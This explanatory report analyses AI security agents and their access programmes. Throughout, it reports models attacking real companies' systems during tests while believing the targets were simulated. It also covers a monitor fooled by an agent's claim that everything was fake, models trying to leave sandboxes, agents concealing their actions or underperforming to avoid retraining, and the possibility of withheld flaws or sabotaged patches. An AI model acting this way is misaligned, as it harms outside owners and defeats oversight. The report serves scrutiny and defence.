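In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and its task. There are good reasons for this view. None of the break-ins could have happened if Irregular's machines had been offline. The models had false information and no defined scope. They kept to their assigned task, did not hide what they had done, and used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Models from four developers went wrong in Irregular's tests, and the faulty set-up was the obvious thing they had in common.

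On 9 September Anthropic withdrew the claim. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also shown two faults of their own, which it calls biased reasoning (reading the evidence in whatever way let them continue) and recklessness. The company now says its July judgement relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic took the results the agent had seen during its run and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the agent had clearly said so in about 1% of its steps. Part of that gap is reasonable, because the agent had been told it had no internet access and so had reason to require stronger evidence, while the fresh copies had not been told this.

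In a second experiment, Anthropic replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the model had been attacking only because it thought nothing was real, it should have gone ahead less often.

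Mythos 5's behaviour did change when the results included an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet. It never took its original route to publishing the package, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

Opus 4.7 comes out of the same kind of experiment looking rather different.

| What Anthropic added to the replay | Replays in which Opus 4.7 still touched the real company's system |
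|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| A note in the instructions forbidding access | 0% |

More proof made no difference, because Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real. It mostly assumed, wrongly, that it had permission because the company had some arrangement with the organisers. It was careless never to check, but it did respond when told otherwise. A properly written scope would probably have been enough for this model, which fits the operational explanation fairly well.

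A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task might not be enough for Mythos 5 on a long job. The reminder stopped the model in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came after it. Real security work can run to thousands of turns.

Anthropic's training decisions also count against the July claim. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. It released the other version, partly because its staff found it much more usable, and now considers this a mistake. It also suspects a more general cause, that models do much of their training on imitation websites and programs and so may tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure. In about 1 in 4,000 episodes of Mythos 5's training, the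 model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by correctly saying it was in a simulation.

The agents could reach strangers' systems because the connection was open, and they kept attacking them for hours because they reasoned that the systems were part of a test. An owner has to worry about both problems, because this reasoning can also make a safeguard fail. One of Anthropic's monitors, an AI model that reviews an agent's records afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the agent's explanation that everything was fake. It flagged about 1% of the agent's actions when it could read the agent's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

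Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which used AI models to grade many of the results. The September findings are less flattering to the company than the July ones, which is a reason to take them seriously. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently. METR's November report on Anthropic covered a different subject, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out.

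### Do newer models recognise real targets better?

In July Anthropic observed that the oldest of its three models had carried on and the newest had stopped, which it called consistent with more advanced models behaving better. It rightly warned against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. Each model had a different task and different evidence that its target was real, so nobody can tell whether the model or the situation made the difference. Even if age had no effect, the newest of three models would have a one-in-three chance of behaving best. The fourth incident doesn't fit the pattern either, because it involved the oldest model of all, which repeatedly asked to stop.

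Anthropic has since made a better comparison by running eight models through the same simulated scenarios. One was a capture-the-flag exercise that no one could solve within its scope. The others were ordinary programming tasks that an agent could finish only by testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox. The models are listed roughly from oldest to newest.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox in the programming jobs |
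|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Newer models did clearly better on the programming jobs, except for Mythos 5. They showed no clear improvement on the exercise, which is much closer to what went wrong. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better on it than Mythos 5 but somewhat worse than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, both of which had broken into real systems. Comparing the newest models only with Mythos 5 therefore gives too favourable a picture.

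The absolute figures are probably too high for ordinary work, because the AI system that ran the scenarios was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. More importantly, they don't show how often a model will mistake a real company for a fake one, which is what an owner needs to know. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions only in runs where they had correctly said that the environment was fake, so no real company was hurt. A simulation can't directly measure how often models make the opposite mistake, because it contains no real companies.

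## What the owner of the software can check

An agent that keeps to its scope can still be wrong about the software. When the clinics' agent finishes searching the booking system, the clinics have a list of reported flaws, some proposed patches and a large amount of code with no reported flaws. They can confirm a reported flaw by reproducing it, and they can test a patch, though tests can't show that it adds no new flaw. They can't confirm that the rest of the code is safe, which may be what they most wanted to know.

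### Reproducing a reported flaw

The clinics' technician can check the report about the appointment letters by repeating the attack on a test copy of the booking system. If one made-up patient can download another's letter, the report is right, and nobody has to trust the agent's reasoning. The technician should do this on a machine the agent can't reach, because the agent's own record of a successful attack is weaker evidence.

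OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes a security agent that has since been renamed Codex Security. Like Mozilla's system, the agent tries to trigger each suspected flaw in a sandbox before reporting it.

Reproducing a flaw shows what the software does, but someone still has to decide whether it is supposed to do that. In May 2026 Daniel Stenberg, cURL's maintainer, received a Mythos report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). His team spent several hours on them and concluded that only one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were shortcomings that cURL's documentation already described, which wouldn't have counted as vulnerabilities even if an agent had demonstrated them.

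### How common false alarms are

In 2025 cURL received 185 security reports, and fewer than 5% described real problems, according to KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes*, a story by the American public broadcaster NPR. Stenberg was convinced that AI had written the bogus ones. The project received twice as many reports as in 2024 but fixed fewer vulnerabilities.

The reports then improved quickly. Stenberg noticed the change in early 2026, after new models came out in late 2025. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, links it to Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. By April cURL was confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, although reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) adds that people from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux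 kernel, reported the same trend in a poll he calls unscientific.

By November the made-up reports had almost disappeared, but the number of remaining false alarms depends on what counts as one. Anthropic's scanner sent cURL 45 claimed vulnerabilities that month, and Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the team's verdict on all of them.

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
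| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The scanner had labelled all 45 reports as vulnerabilities and was right about 11% of them, a worse result than Stenberg's early count of 34 reports had suggested. But 41 of the reports (91%) identified something worth fixing. He concludes that the reports are of high quality but that the scanner labels bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. His team had also recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, which would have reduced the share of reports that qualified.

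Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are real is open to a similar question. Its public ledger includes 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) asks how the company accounts for them. A duplicate can describe a real flaw, but a maintainer still has to read it. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's own figures, finds that some of it is valid and some rests on a misreading. Outsiders can't verify the claim for the whole programme, because the ledger omits flaws that partners find and quietly repair in their own software.

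Claude has also tended to overrate how serious its findings are. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the ratings that Claude and the software's maintainers gave the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, the top two grades, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Claude's ratings would therefore give an owner little help in deciding which flaws to repair first, because nearly all of them would be rated high or critical.

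Successful examples don't show how often a model is wrong. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it said that contractors who reviewed 198 findings had agreed with the model's severity rating 89% of the time. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie object that this leaves out how often the model's unfiltered output contained false alarms. The 198 findings could have come from a list of 250 or of 25,000. Schneier and Lie also cite research on similar models in which an AI that detected nearly every real bug also reported plausible-sounding flaws in patched code.

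The clinics could run that test themselves. They would add the missing check to the booking system, give the agent the corrected code and see whether it still reports the flaw.

### Testing a patch

The technician can test the agent's patch by repeating the attack, which should now fail, and checking that patients can still open their own letters. This will catch many bad patches. But if the system has 10,000 patients and 50,000 letters, there are 500 million combinations of patient and letter, and nobody will try them all. Even trying them all would miss the same flaw in a button that emails a patient a copy of a letter, if the button uses separate code. The patch might also lock out a parent who is allowed to read a child's letters.

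Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a small piece of code never breaks a certain rule, but someone still has to think of every rule that matters.

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested how well agents patch software while under attack. They ran 23 contests between pairs of AI teams, all using Claude Sonnet 4. Each team had a copy of the same vulnerable machine. One agent defended it and another attacked the opponent's copy. Each contest lasted 15 minutes, during which the competition platform checked whether each machine's services still worked.

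| Result | Teams out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Patched at least one vulnerability | 25 | 54.3% |
| Also kept the services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Also kept every attacker out | 7 | 15.2% |

The fall in the share is striking, even though the share could not have risen, because each row adds a condition. Of the 25 teams that patched something, 14 failed to keep the services fully available. The patches did not always cause this, since the defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw. In two contests, both teams lost points for availability although neither had patched anything.

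The attacking agents got into the opponent's machine in 28.3% of cases, well below the 54.3% for patching. But the difference between the attack rate and either of the stricter measures of defence could be due to chance. AI therefore looks better at defence than at attack only if a patch that interrupts the service counts as a success.

Even the 15.2% includes machines that survived because the attacker never found a way in, so their patches may not have been sound. On the other hand, Sonnet 4 is much weaker than the models that defenders used in 2026, and 15 minutes is very little time. The sample is also small, so the true rate behind the 23.9% could be anywhere from about 14% to 38%. These figures don't reliably predict how often Astra or Mythos would succeed, but they are a good reason to ask what a developer means by "patched".

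The evidence from 2026 is less precise but comes from real software. Some of the patches that Anthropic's scanner proposed to cURL in November were almost exactly right. More often, Stenberg says, people had to work through an overlong report and write the fix themselves. He had already found in the spring that AI-written patches were usually incomplete, and *Approaching zero bugs?* (Stenberg, 2026) describes some as "downright buggy". This is one maintainer's judgement, based on one carefully written program, and he gives no failure rate.

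The completely wrong report among the 45 shows how testing can fail. It had the safe and unsafe behaviour reversed, and its recommended patch would have created the vulnerability it described. If the agent had also written the test for that patch, the test would probably have checked for the wrong behaviour, and the patch would have passed. A person who knew what cURL was supposed to do caught the mistake.

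Faster patch-writing may not save a maintainer much time. Stenberg told NPR that most of the effort goes into getting everyone to agree that something is a problem, and that fixing it is fairly quick after that.

Open-source projects get one extra check. As soon as cURL announces a fix, for example, researchers use AI to search for anything the fix missed and for similar mistakes elsewhere in the program. Researchers don't do this for the clinics' booking system, which is private, so the clinics would have to pay someone to look.

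### Code in which the agent reports nothing

Mythos's May report on cURL covered 178,000 lines and found no errors in how the program handles memory and nothing wrong in the most heavily used parts. A result like this can mean that the code is sound, that the agent missed something, that it never properly looked, or that it left something out on purpose. A log of the files it opened helps the owner check whether it looked, but an agent can open a file and still misunderstand it.

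Later findings suggest that Mythos missed some vulnerabilities. On 12 June, about five weeks after the report arrived, cURL had 18 vulnerabilities waiting for public announcement, five more than a week earlier, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. Mythos had failed to report at least one of those five, unless they were all in code added since the scan. A security engineer had also just spent a week examining cURL, presumably with OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues, one of which the team was treating as a vulnerability. By November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026.

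An owner can measure how much an agent misses by planting flaws in the code and counting how many it finds. OpenAI did something similar with Aardvark, which found 92% of the known and planted flaws in a set of test programs. If it found unknown flaws at the same rate, a search that found 46 would have missed about four. But someone had already found the known flaws, and people plant the kinds of mistakes they can think of. The rate for flaws that nobody has thought of could be much lower.

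Stenberg proposes another check, the age of each newly found vulnerability. If the tools have found nearly all the old flaws, new discoveries should mostly be in recently written code. In April the typical age of newly found flaws in cURL had not begun to fall, and he concluded that the project was not close to running out of bugs.

### Estimating what two searches missed

The owner can use two independent searches of the same code to estimate how many flaws both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

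Suppose one search of the booking system finds 120 flaws, a second finds 100, and 60 appear on both lists. The second search found 60 of the first search's 120, or half. If it is equally good at finding all the others, its 100 flaws are about half of the total, which must therefore be about 200. In general,

estimated total = (flaws in first search × flaws in second search) / flaws in both

which here is 120 × 100 / 60 = 200. Between them, the searches found 120 + 100 − 60 = 160 different flaws, so about 40 remain unfound. Luck alone could move the estimated total by about 20 in either direction.

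The clinics would have to remove false alarms first and decide which reports describe the same flaw. If they wrongly treated 20 of the shared flaws as different, the overlap would fall to 40 and the estimate would rise to 300.

A more serious problem is that the searches may not be independent. If both systems find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, their results will overlap more than those of independent searches would, making it look as if few flaws remain. For example, a program might have 100 easy flaws, which each system has a 90% chance of finding, and 200 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding.

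| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually in the program | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Found by each system | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Found by both | 81 | 2 | 83 |

The formula gives 110 × 110 / 83, or about 146 flaws. The two systems have found 137 between them, so the owner would think only nine remained when 163 actually did.

AI systems probably share blind spots. Schneier and Lie argue that language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and popular open-source programs, and are likely to do worse on medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking software. A booking system that only a few hundred clinics use may be in the second group. Stenberg adds that the AI tools he has seen find new examples of familiar kinds of mistakes, but none has yet reported a completely new kind. Two models from different companies may have learned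 from much the same public code, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem.

The clinics would do better to pair the agent with something that works differently, such as an experienced human tester or a program that feeds the system random input. Even then, they should treat the 40 as a probable minimum. But the estimate will be too high if one search concentrates on the web pages and the other on the database, because the two will share few flaws even if together they have found nearly everything.

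### Flaws withheld on purpose

An agent can make honest mistakes, but it would be more troubling if it deliberately failed to report a flaw it had found, or wrote a patch that left a way in. It might do this because its training gave it aims its developer didn't intend, or because someone tampered with it.

No deployed system is publicly known to have deliberately hidden a flaw from a client or weakened a client's patch, but AI systems have behaved in related ways. Agents have disguised or failed to report what they had done, as in AISI's July incident and OpenAI's research dashboard case. In tests, models have also deliberately performed badly when they had information suggesting that a high score would lead to restrictions or retraining.

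The lack of known cases of deliberate sabotage is only mildly reassuring, because a flaw the AI found and withheld looks just like one it missed. The backwards cURL patch was presumably an honest mistake, and nobody seems to have suggested otherwise, but the patch alone couldn't have proved that. But ordinary mistakes are common and deliberate sabotage is so far hypothetical, so an owner who finds a bad patch should assume it was a mistake unless other evidence points to sabotage.

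A second, independent search offers some protection. Suppose the first system finds 120 flaws but hides half of them at random. It reports 60, and 30 of these are also among the 100 that the second system reports. The owner can then estimate the total number of flaws as 60 × 100 / 30 = 200, the same as if the first system had hidden nothing. The two reports cover only 130 different flaws, so the owner can infer that about 70 are missing, but not whether the first system missed them or hid them.

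This protection fails if both systems hide the same flaws, which is more likely if they are copies of one model. If both hide the same quarter of the flaws, the lists shrink to 90 and 75, with 45 in common, and the estimate falls to 150. The owner then knows of 120 flaws and expects to find another 30, but 80 remain.

Planting flaws helps less here, because a system that recognises a test can report everything in it and still hide flaws elsewhere.

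A withheld flaw and a sabotaged patch also do different amounts of harm. If the agent hides a flaw that was already in the booking system, the system is as secure as it was before the search, unless someone uses what the agent learned. The harm comes mainly from how the clinics respond, for example if they take a short list of flaws as proof of safety and cancel the yearly visit from a human tester. A sabotaged patch makes the software less secure as soon as the clinics install it, but it is easier to catch because a reviewer can read a patch of a few lines, while a hidden flaw could be anywhere in the program.

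## Limits on who may use the system

Defenders and attackers ask AI systems for much the same help, so Anthropic and OpenAI make the public versions of their models refuse a lot of security work. They lift some of these restrictions for people who can show their identity and their reason for needing the help. This can prevent misuse only if the developer rejects applicants who would misuse the system and notices when an approved user starts using it for a different purpose.

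### The programmes

Anthropic chose the first organisations to use Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it added about 150 more, bringing the total to roughly 200 (Tolomia, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, 2026). On 6 October it merged this programme, Glasswing, with its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had given vetted teams looser filters on less capable models. Defenders now apply for one of three tiers of access.

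OpenAI's Daybreak has two tiers, Blue and Red. In June, only about 30 partners could use its specialised cyber model, according to the newsletter CyberMaterial. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that Daybreak as a whole had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by September. Google runs a limited pilot.

| Programme | Who can join | What members can do | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
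| Glasswing, April to October | Organisations chosen by Anthropic: at first mostly technology companies, from June also providers of critical infrastructure | Use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own and open-source software | About 50 organisations in April, 200 in June |
| Anthropic Defense | Organisations and individuals | Investigate break-ins, analyse malicious software, confirm suspected flaws | No default limit on users |
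| Anthropic Red Team | Organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission | All of that, plus authorised attacks and exploit development | Up to 75 users each |
| Anthropic Specialized | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight control | The same, with the fewest blocks | Up to 25 users each |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Use OpenAI's general models without the outer cyber filters | 2,000 organisations and workspaces in both Daybreak tiers |
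| Daybreak Red | Approved users who do advanced security research | Use specialised models trained to refuse less | GPT-6 Cyber open to selected members only |

### What an applicant has to prove

An individual who wants Defense Access must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, according to the early December version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number and describe its security work. It must also attest that its staff use a second login step and that it replaces the keys its programs use to reach the model at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. Anthropic aims to answer applications within two days. Regional hospitals and town utilities qualify, according to NexPanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, a Spanish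 version of the company's announcement, so a clinic could too.

Red Team Access requires more evidence. A company with its own attack team must document its security programme, name the team's leader and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. It must also attest to background checks and limits on outgoing network traffic. An established testing firm makes the same attestations but needs only one proof of its standing, such as a recent credit for a flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Such a credit is weaker evidence of skill than it used to be, because a hobbyist with an AI model can now find a serious flaw in two hours.

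Approval normally covers work on the member's own code, products and infrastructure. If the clinics hire a testing firm, that firm needs separate approval to use the model for customers.

Under an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company may turn away an organisation if it cannot confirm the organisation's identity or fears that someone could force the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It expects to reject some eligible applicants by mistake, and they can reapply after a week.

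### What the filters let through

Anthropic tested the tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multi-stage cyber challenges five times each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results.

| Access | Attempts blocked, out of 50 | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense | 46 | 4 |
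| Red Team | 0 | 34 |

The model succeeds 67.6% of the time without safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). That is practically the same as its 34 out of 50 (68%) under Red Team Access, so for this kind of work Red Team Access amounts to having no filter.

The Defense filters stopped about 30 of the 34 attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but an impostor with Defense Access could keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 8% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 57%. The real risk may well be lower, because all four successes could have come from one easy challenge and each blocked attempt gives Anthropic another reason to look at the account.

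These trials don't measure how often the filters block legitimate defensive work, which Anthropic admits still happens in every tier. They also can't show whether the blocks that remain on Red Team Access are effective, because none of the 50 attempts triggered one. Those blocks are meant to stop members from deploying ransomware, which locks a victim's files for money, or attacking high-risk safety systems.

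### What the 95% figure measures

OpenAI published another comparison in August. It wrote a set of requests for advanced work, such as getting past a login check or linking several exploits together, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
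| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

One sample request is for a program that bypasses the password store on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied and the others refused. Both an investigator examining a hacked laptop and the person who hacked it might need such a program.

The figures measure how often the models complied, not how good the answers were or whether the person asking had permission to attack anything. OpenAI built the test around sensitive requests, so Sol's 1.5% doesn't mean the public model refuses nearly all security work. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* describes the change as one in compliance rather than raw intelligence. OpenAI's other tests support this, since GPT-5.6-Cyber did slightly worse than Sol at finding flaws and writing them up.

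Removing the outer filters made little difference on these requests (1.5% versus 2.0%), because Sol's own training still led it to refuse. The main relaxation comes from training a second model to comply more readily. Anyone who stole that model could use it without passing an identity check.

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in a test of remote attacks, while Astra on Daybreak Blue refused all of them.

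### Records, reviews and removal

Anthropic keeps data on what members do, and by default people review the activity that its automatic systems flag. But organisations that already had an exemption from data retention for Anthropic's strongest models can use the programme without Anthropic storing their data. If someone stole an account at one of these organisations, Anthropic would have much less data to review afterwards. The company plans to let eligible members keep the records on cloud systems they control.

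OpenAI's controls include monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations. Since September, individual Daybreak accounts have also needed a physical security key. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added identity and account requirements and more frequent check-ins between the model and the company during high-risk work, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

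Some misuse by approved testers will look like normal work in a record of their commands. A tester may type the same commands to attack a client as to attack a stranger, and the developer usually sees the target's address but not the contract authorising the test.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can also remove members for serving customers without approval. If a Red Team organisation on Anthropic's own developer platform exceeds its limit of 75 users, it loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. Removal prevents further use, but the member keeps any exploits it has already saved.

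Another approach is to give users the model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from people who can give the model instructions directly. Customers of its scanning tool, Claude Security, receive a list of flaws in their code and suggested patches, but cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. This reduces the risk considerably, although a list of flaws is also useful to a thief. OpenAI lets firms such as IBM and Cisco build its cyber models into their own products and services, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. OpenAI says in its description of the scheme that the approved partners' customers don't get access to the models themselves.

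### Why vetting users doesn't fix the agent

None of these limits would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's own staff had started the agents and would have passed any identity check.

Restricting access can make an agent's mistakes more dangerous if approved users get weaker safeguards. A filter that blocks an honest tester's intended attack might also stop the tester's agent from attacking a stranger's server by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards add risk from misaligned models as well as from malicious users.

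Some entry conditions help indirectly, by restricting what the agent can reach. Anthropic, for example, requires Red Team members to limit outgoing traffic. If the operators of Irregular's tests had done the same, several companies might have avoided a break-in. But this restriction would work just as well for unvetted users.

### Who gets protection first

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues against tiered access. It objects that Glasswing favoured large, well-known companies while everyone else waited, and that attackers didn't have to wait. It would let the market decide who gets the best models.

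Anthropic started with large firms because so much else runs on their software. A hospital benefits from a repaired browser or operating system if it installs the update, even if it has never heard of Glasswing. That is a good reason to include Apple and the Linux Foundation, but repairing their software doesn't fix flaws in a booking system that only a few hundred clinics use, or in the control software of a pumping station.

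The June expansion added more organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people each, a standard that nearly every hospital would fail to meet. In the same announcement, it said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Even if that means only 200,000, Glasswing had reached 0.1% of them. Smaller defenders could apply for access to Mythos from October, six months after the first partners received it.

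Makers of industrial equipment have a lot to gain. In a mock power plant, the security firm Dragos used GPT-6 Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in software that engineers use to manage protective relays, the devices that control when a circuit breaker cuts the power.

To address the inequality, OpenAI committed $1 billion in September to subsidised access, training and technical support. Priority goes to American water and electricity operators, local governments, small banks and other organisations with few security staff. OpenAI wants recipients to use the subsidy within six months. If spent entirely on computing, the $1 billion would pay for about 800 searches the size of October's Linux run. The subsidy's true value is harder to judge because OpenAI sets the prices of the services it is subsidising.

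A subsidy also doesn't give a water company the right to change software somebody else wrote. The company can correct its settings and disconnect exposed machines, which may be the most urgent work, but it depends on the manufacturer to fix a flaw in a pump controller. OpenAI seems to recognise that access isn't enough, since its plan includes guided training for public bodies and water systems.

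R Street defends its alternative with the example of a bank and an attacker who have the same model. The bank can search its own source code, while the attacker can't see it. That advantage holds for private code, but both sides can read open-source software, and the backlog of unrepaired flaws shows that defenders often fail to use their head start. General release would also help criminals exploit well-protected software, a task at which open-weight models still lag.

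Restricting who can build exploits makes more sense than restricting who can search their own code for flaws, and Anthropic roughly makes this distinction. Users can have its public models review their code for vulnerabilities and repair known ones without having to apply first. The clinics' supplier could probably have found the missing check on the appointment letters that way.

### Thin checks and leaks

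Max Justicz, who runs the technical side of a robotics start-up and looks for security flaws as a hobby, told TechCrunch that he joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence. He then pointed GPT-5.6 Sol at code in which he had once found a bug and asked for others at least as serious. Two hours later he had a severe vulnerability affecting servers that run Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that Justicz told the maintainers, who patched it.

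Justicz's result weakens one defence of the light check, which is that Blue lifts few refusals, and hardly any on OpenAI's own test. He only needed a model that would look for bugs, and somebody with a stolen licence could have made the same request and kept the answer to themselves. Justicz believes that OpenAI has since made Blue worse at finding vulnerabilities, which would reduce both the danger and the benefit.

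A stricter check can confirm a person's identity and employer, but not how they will use the system later. The risk also grows with the number of users. If 200 organisations each had 25 users, 5,000 people would have access. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in a thousand of them misuses the system or loses control of an account in a given year. That would mean five cases a year on average, and a 99% chance of at least one. Background checks and short-lived keys can lower the rate, but a developer should still plan for some misuse and some lost accounts.

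Such a leak may have happened within weeks of Glasswing's launch. SC Media's *Why Anthropic was right to form Project Glasswing*, a column by Aaron Beardslee of the security company Securonix, mentions a Bloomberg report that Mythos had ended up with threat actors. Beardslee doesn't say who they were, how they got access or whether they attacked anyone. One secondhand sentence isn't enough to establish that the leak happened, let alone that poor vetting caused it. There is firmer evidence that access to other frontier models is resold, because Google's researchers have described the shops that sell it.

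Beardslee supports restricting access, and thinks a head start for selected defenders won't help much if the model later reaches everyone. A leaked account does far less damage than a model that people can download, because the developer can close the account but nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

### Defenders who still get refused

Vetted defenders have complained about refusals all year. On OpenAI's test, GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model meant for specialists, still turned down or failed more than 40% of requests. Anthropic doesn't accept individuals for Red Team Access, its tier for developing exploits, so an unpaid maintainer working alone can't get it, though they can use the Defense tier to confirm a flaw. Organisations that qualify may wait longer than the two weeks Anthropic aims for, because demand is high. Attackers who use open-weight models don't face these refusals.

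How unfair this is depends on what the open models can do. R Street cites a test by Aisle, which sells help with fixing vulnerabilities, in which all eight models detected a flaw that Mythos had made famous, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. But Aisle gave the models the relevant code, so they only had to recognise the flaw, not search an entire operating system for it. The result is better evidence that cheap models can understand a bug than that they could have replaced Mythos.

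The complaint is most convincing when a defender has to prove that a flaw is dangerous before anyone will fix it. Refusing to help then leaves the flaw open and protects nobody, unless the person asking is an attacker posing as a defender. But a filter loose enough never to block an honest maintainer will sometimes help an attacker. Anthropic acknowledged in June that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards both strong and precise enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone.

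### Offensive power in a few hands

Restricted access leaves a few companies with tools that almost nobody else has. Their researchers can use the models without applying to anyone. OpenAI had working exploits for hundreds of Linux flaws before the maintainers knew about them. The companies also choose which customers get similar power.

Anthropic is wary of organisations that work mainly for armed forces, spies or police, while OpenAI counts defence and law enforcement organisations among Daybreak's members. A police force can have good defensive reasons to join, since criminals attack its computers too, but the same model could help it break into a suspect's phone. Outsiders can't tell from a list of approved uses how the force uses the model.

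Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access, so a French grid operator that wants to use this tier on its own control systems must pass a review involving the US government. The government knows about threats that Anthropic doesn't. But it also has agencies that collect vulnerabilities for attack, and the WannaCry attack used hacking tools stolen from one of them. Anthropic's published rules don't specify what the government examines or what it may do with the information. Existing Glasswing members move into the tier without a new review for the models they already use.

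Other governments also want access to the models. According to an article reposted on longform.social, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its model while Anthropic was sharing Mythos mainly with selected American firms. That may allow the Commission to examine the risks, but it doesn't give European companies any control over who gets access.

Wider access would give more people, including some criminals, the power to find and exploit software flaws, and a small group is easier to monitor than a large one. But most of the monitors belong to the same companies as the people they monitor. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be best placed to run large security projects of this kind in the long term. Under the October programme, Anthropic still decides who gets access, jointly with the government for the highest tier.

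Anthropic's control over access may not last. In June it expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. If they did, its vetting of users would also become less useful.

### What the state has done, and which duties are law

In June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive covering Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models of the same class. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with hacking work blocked. Anthropic describes the directive as an order to suspend all access. R Street describes it as a ban on use by foreign nationals that in practice shut out everyone, including American defenders. Both accounts could be accurate, because US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, and a company that can't check every user's nationality may have to close the service to everyone.

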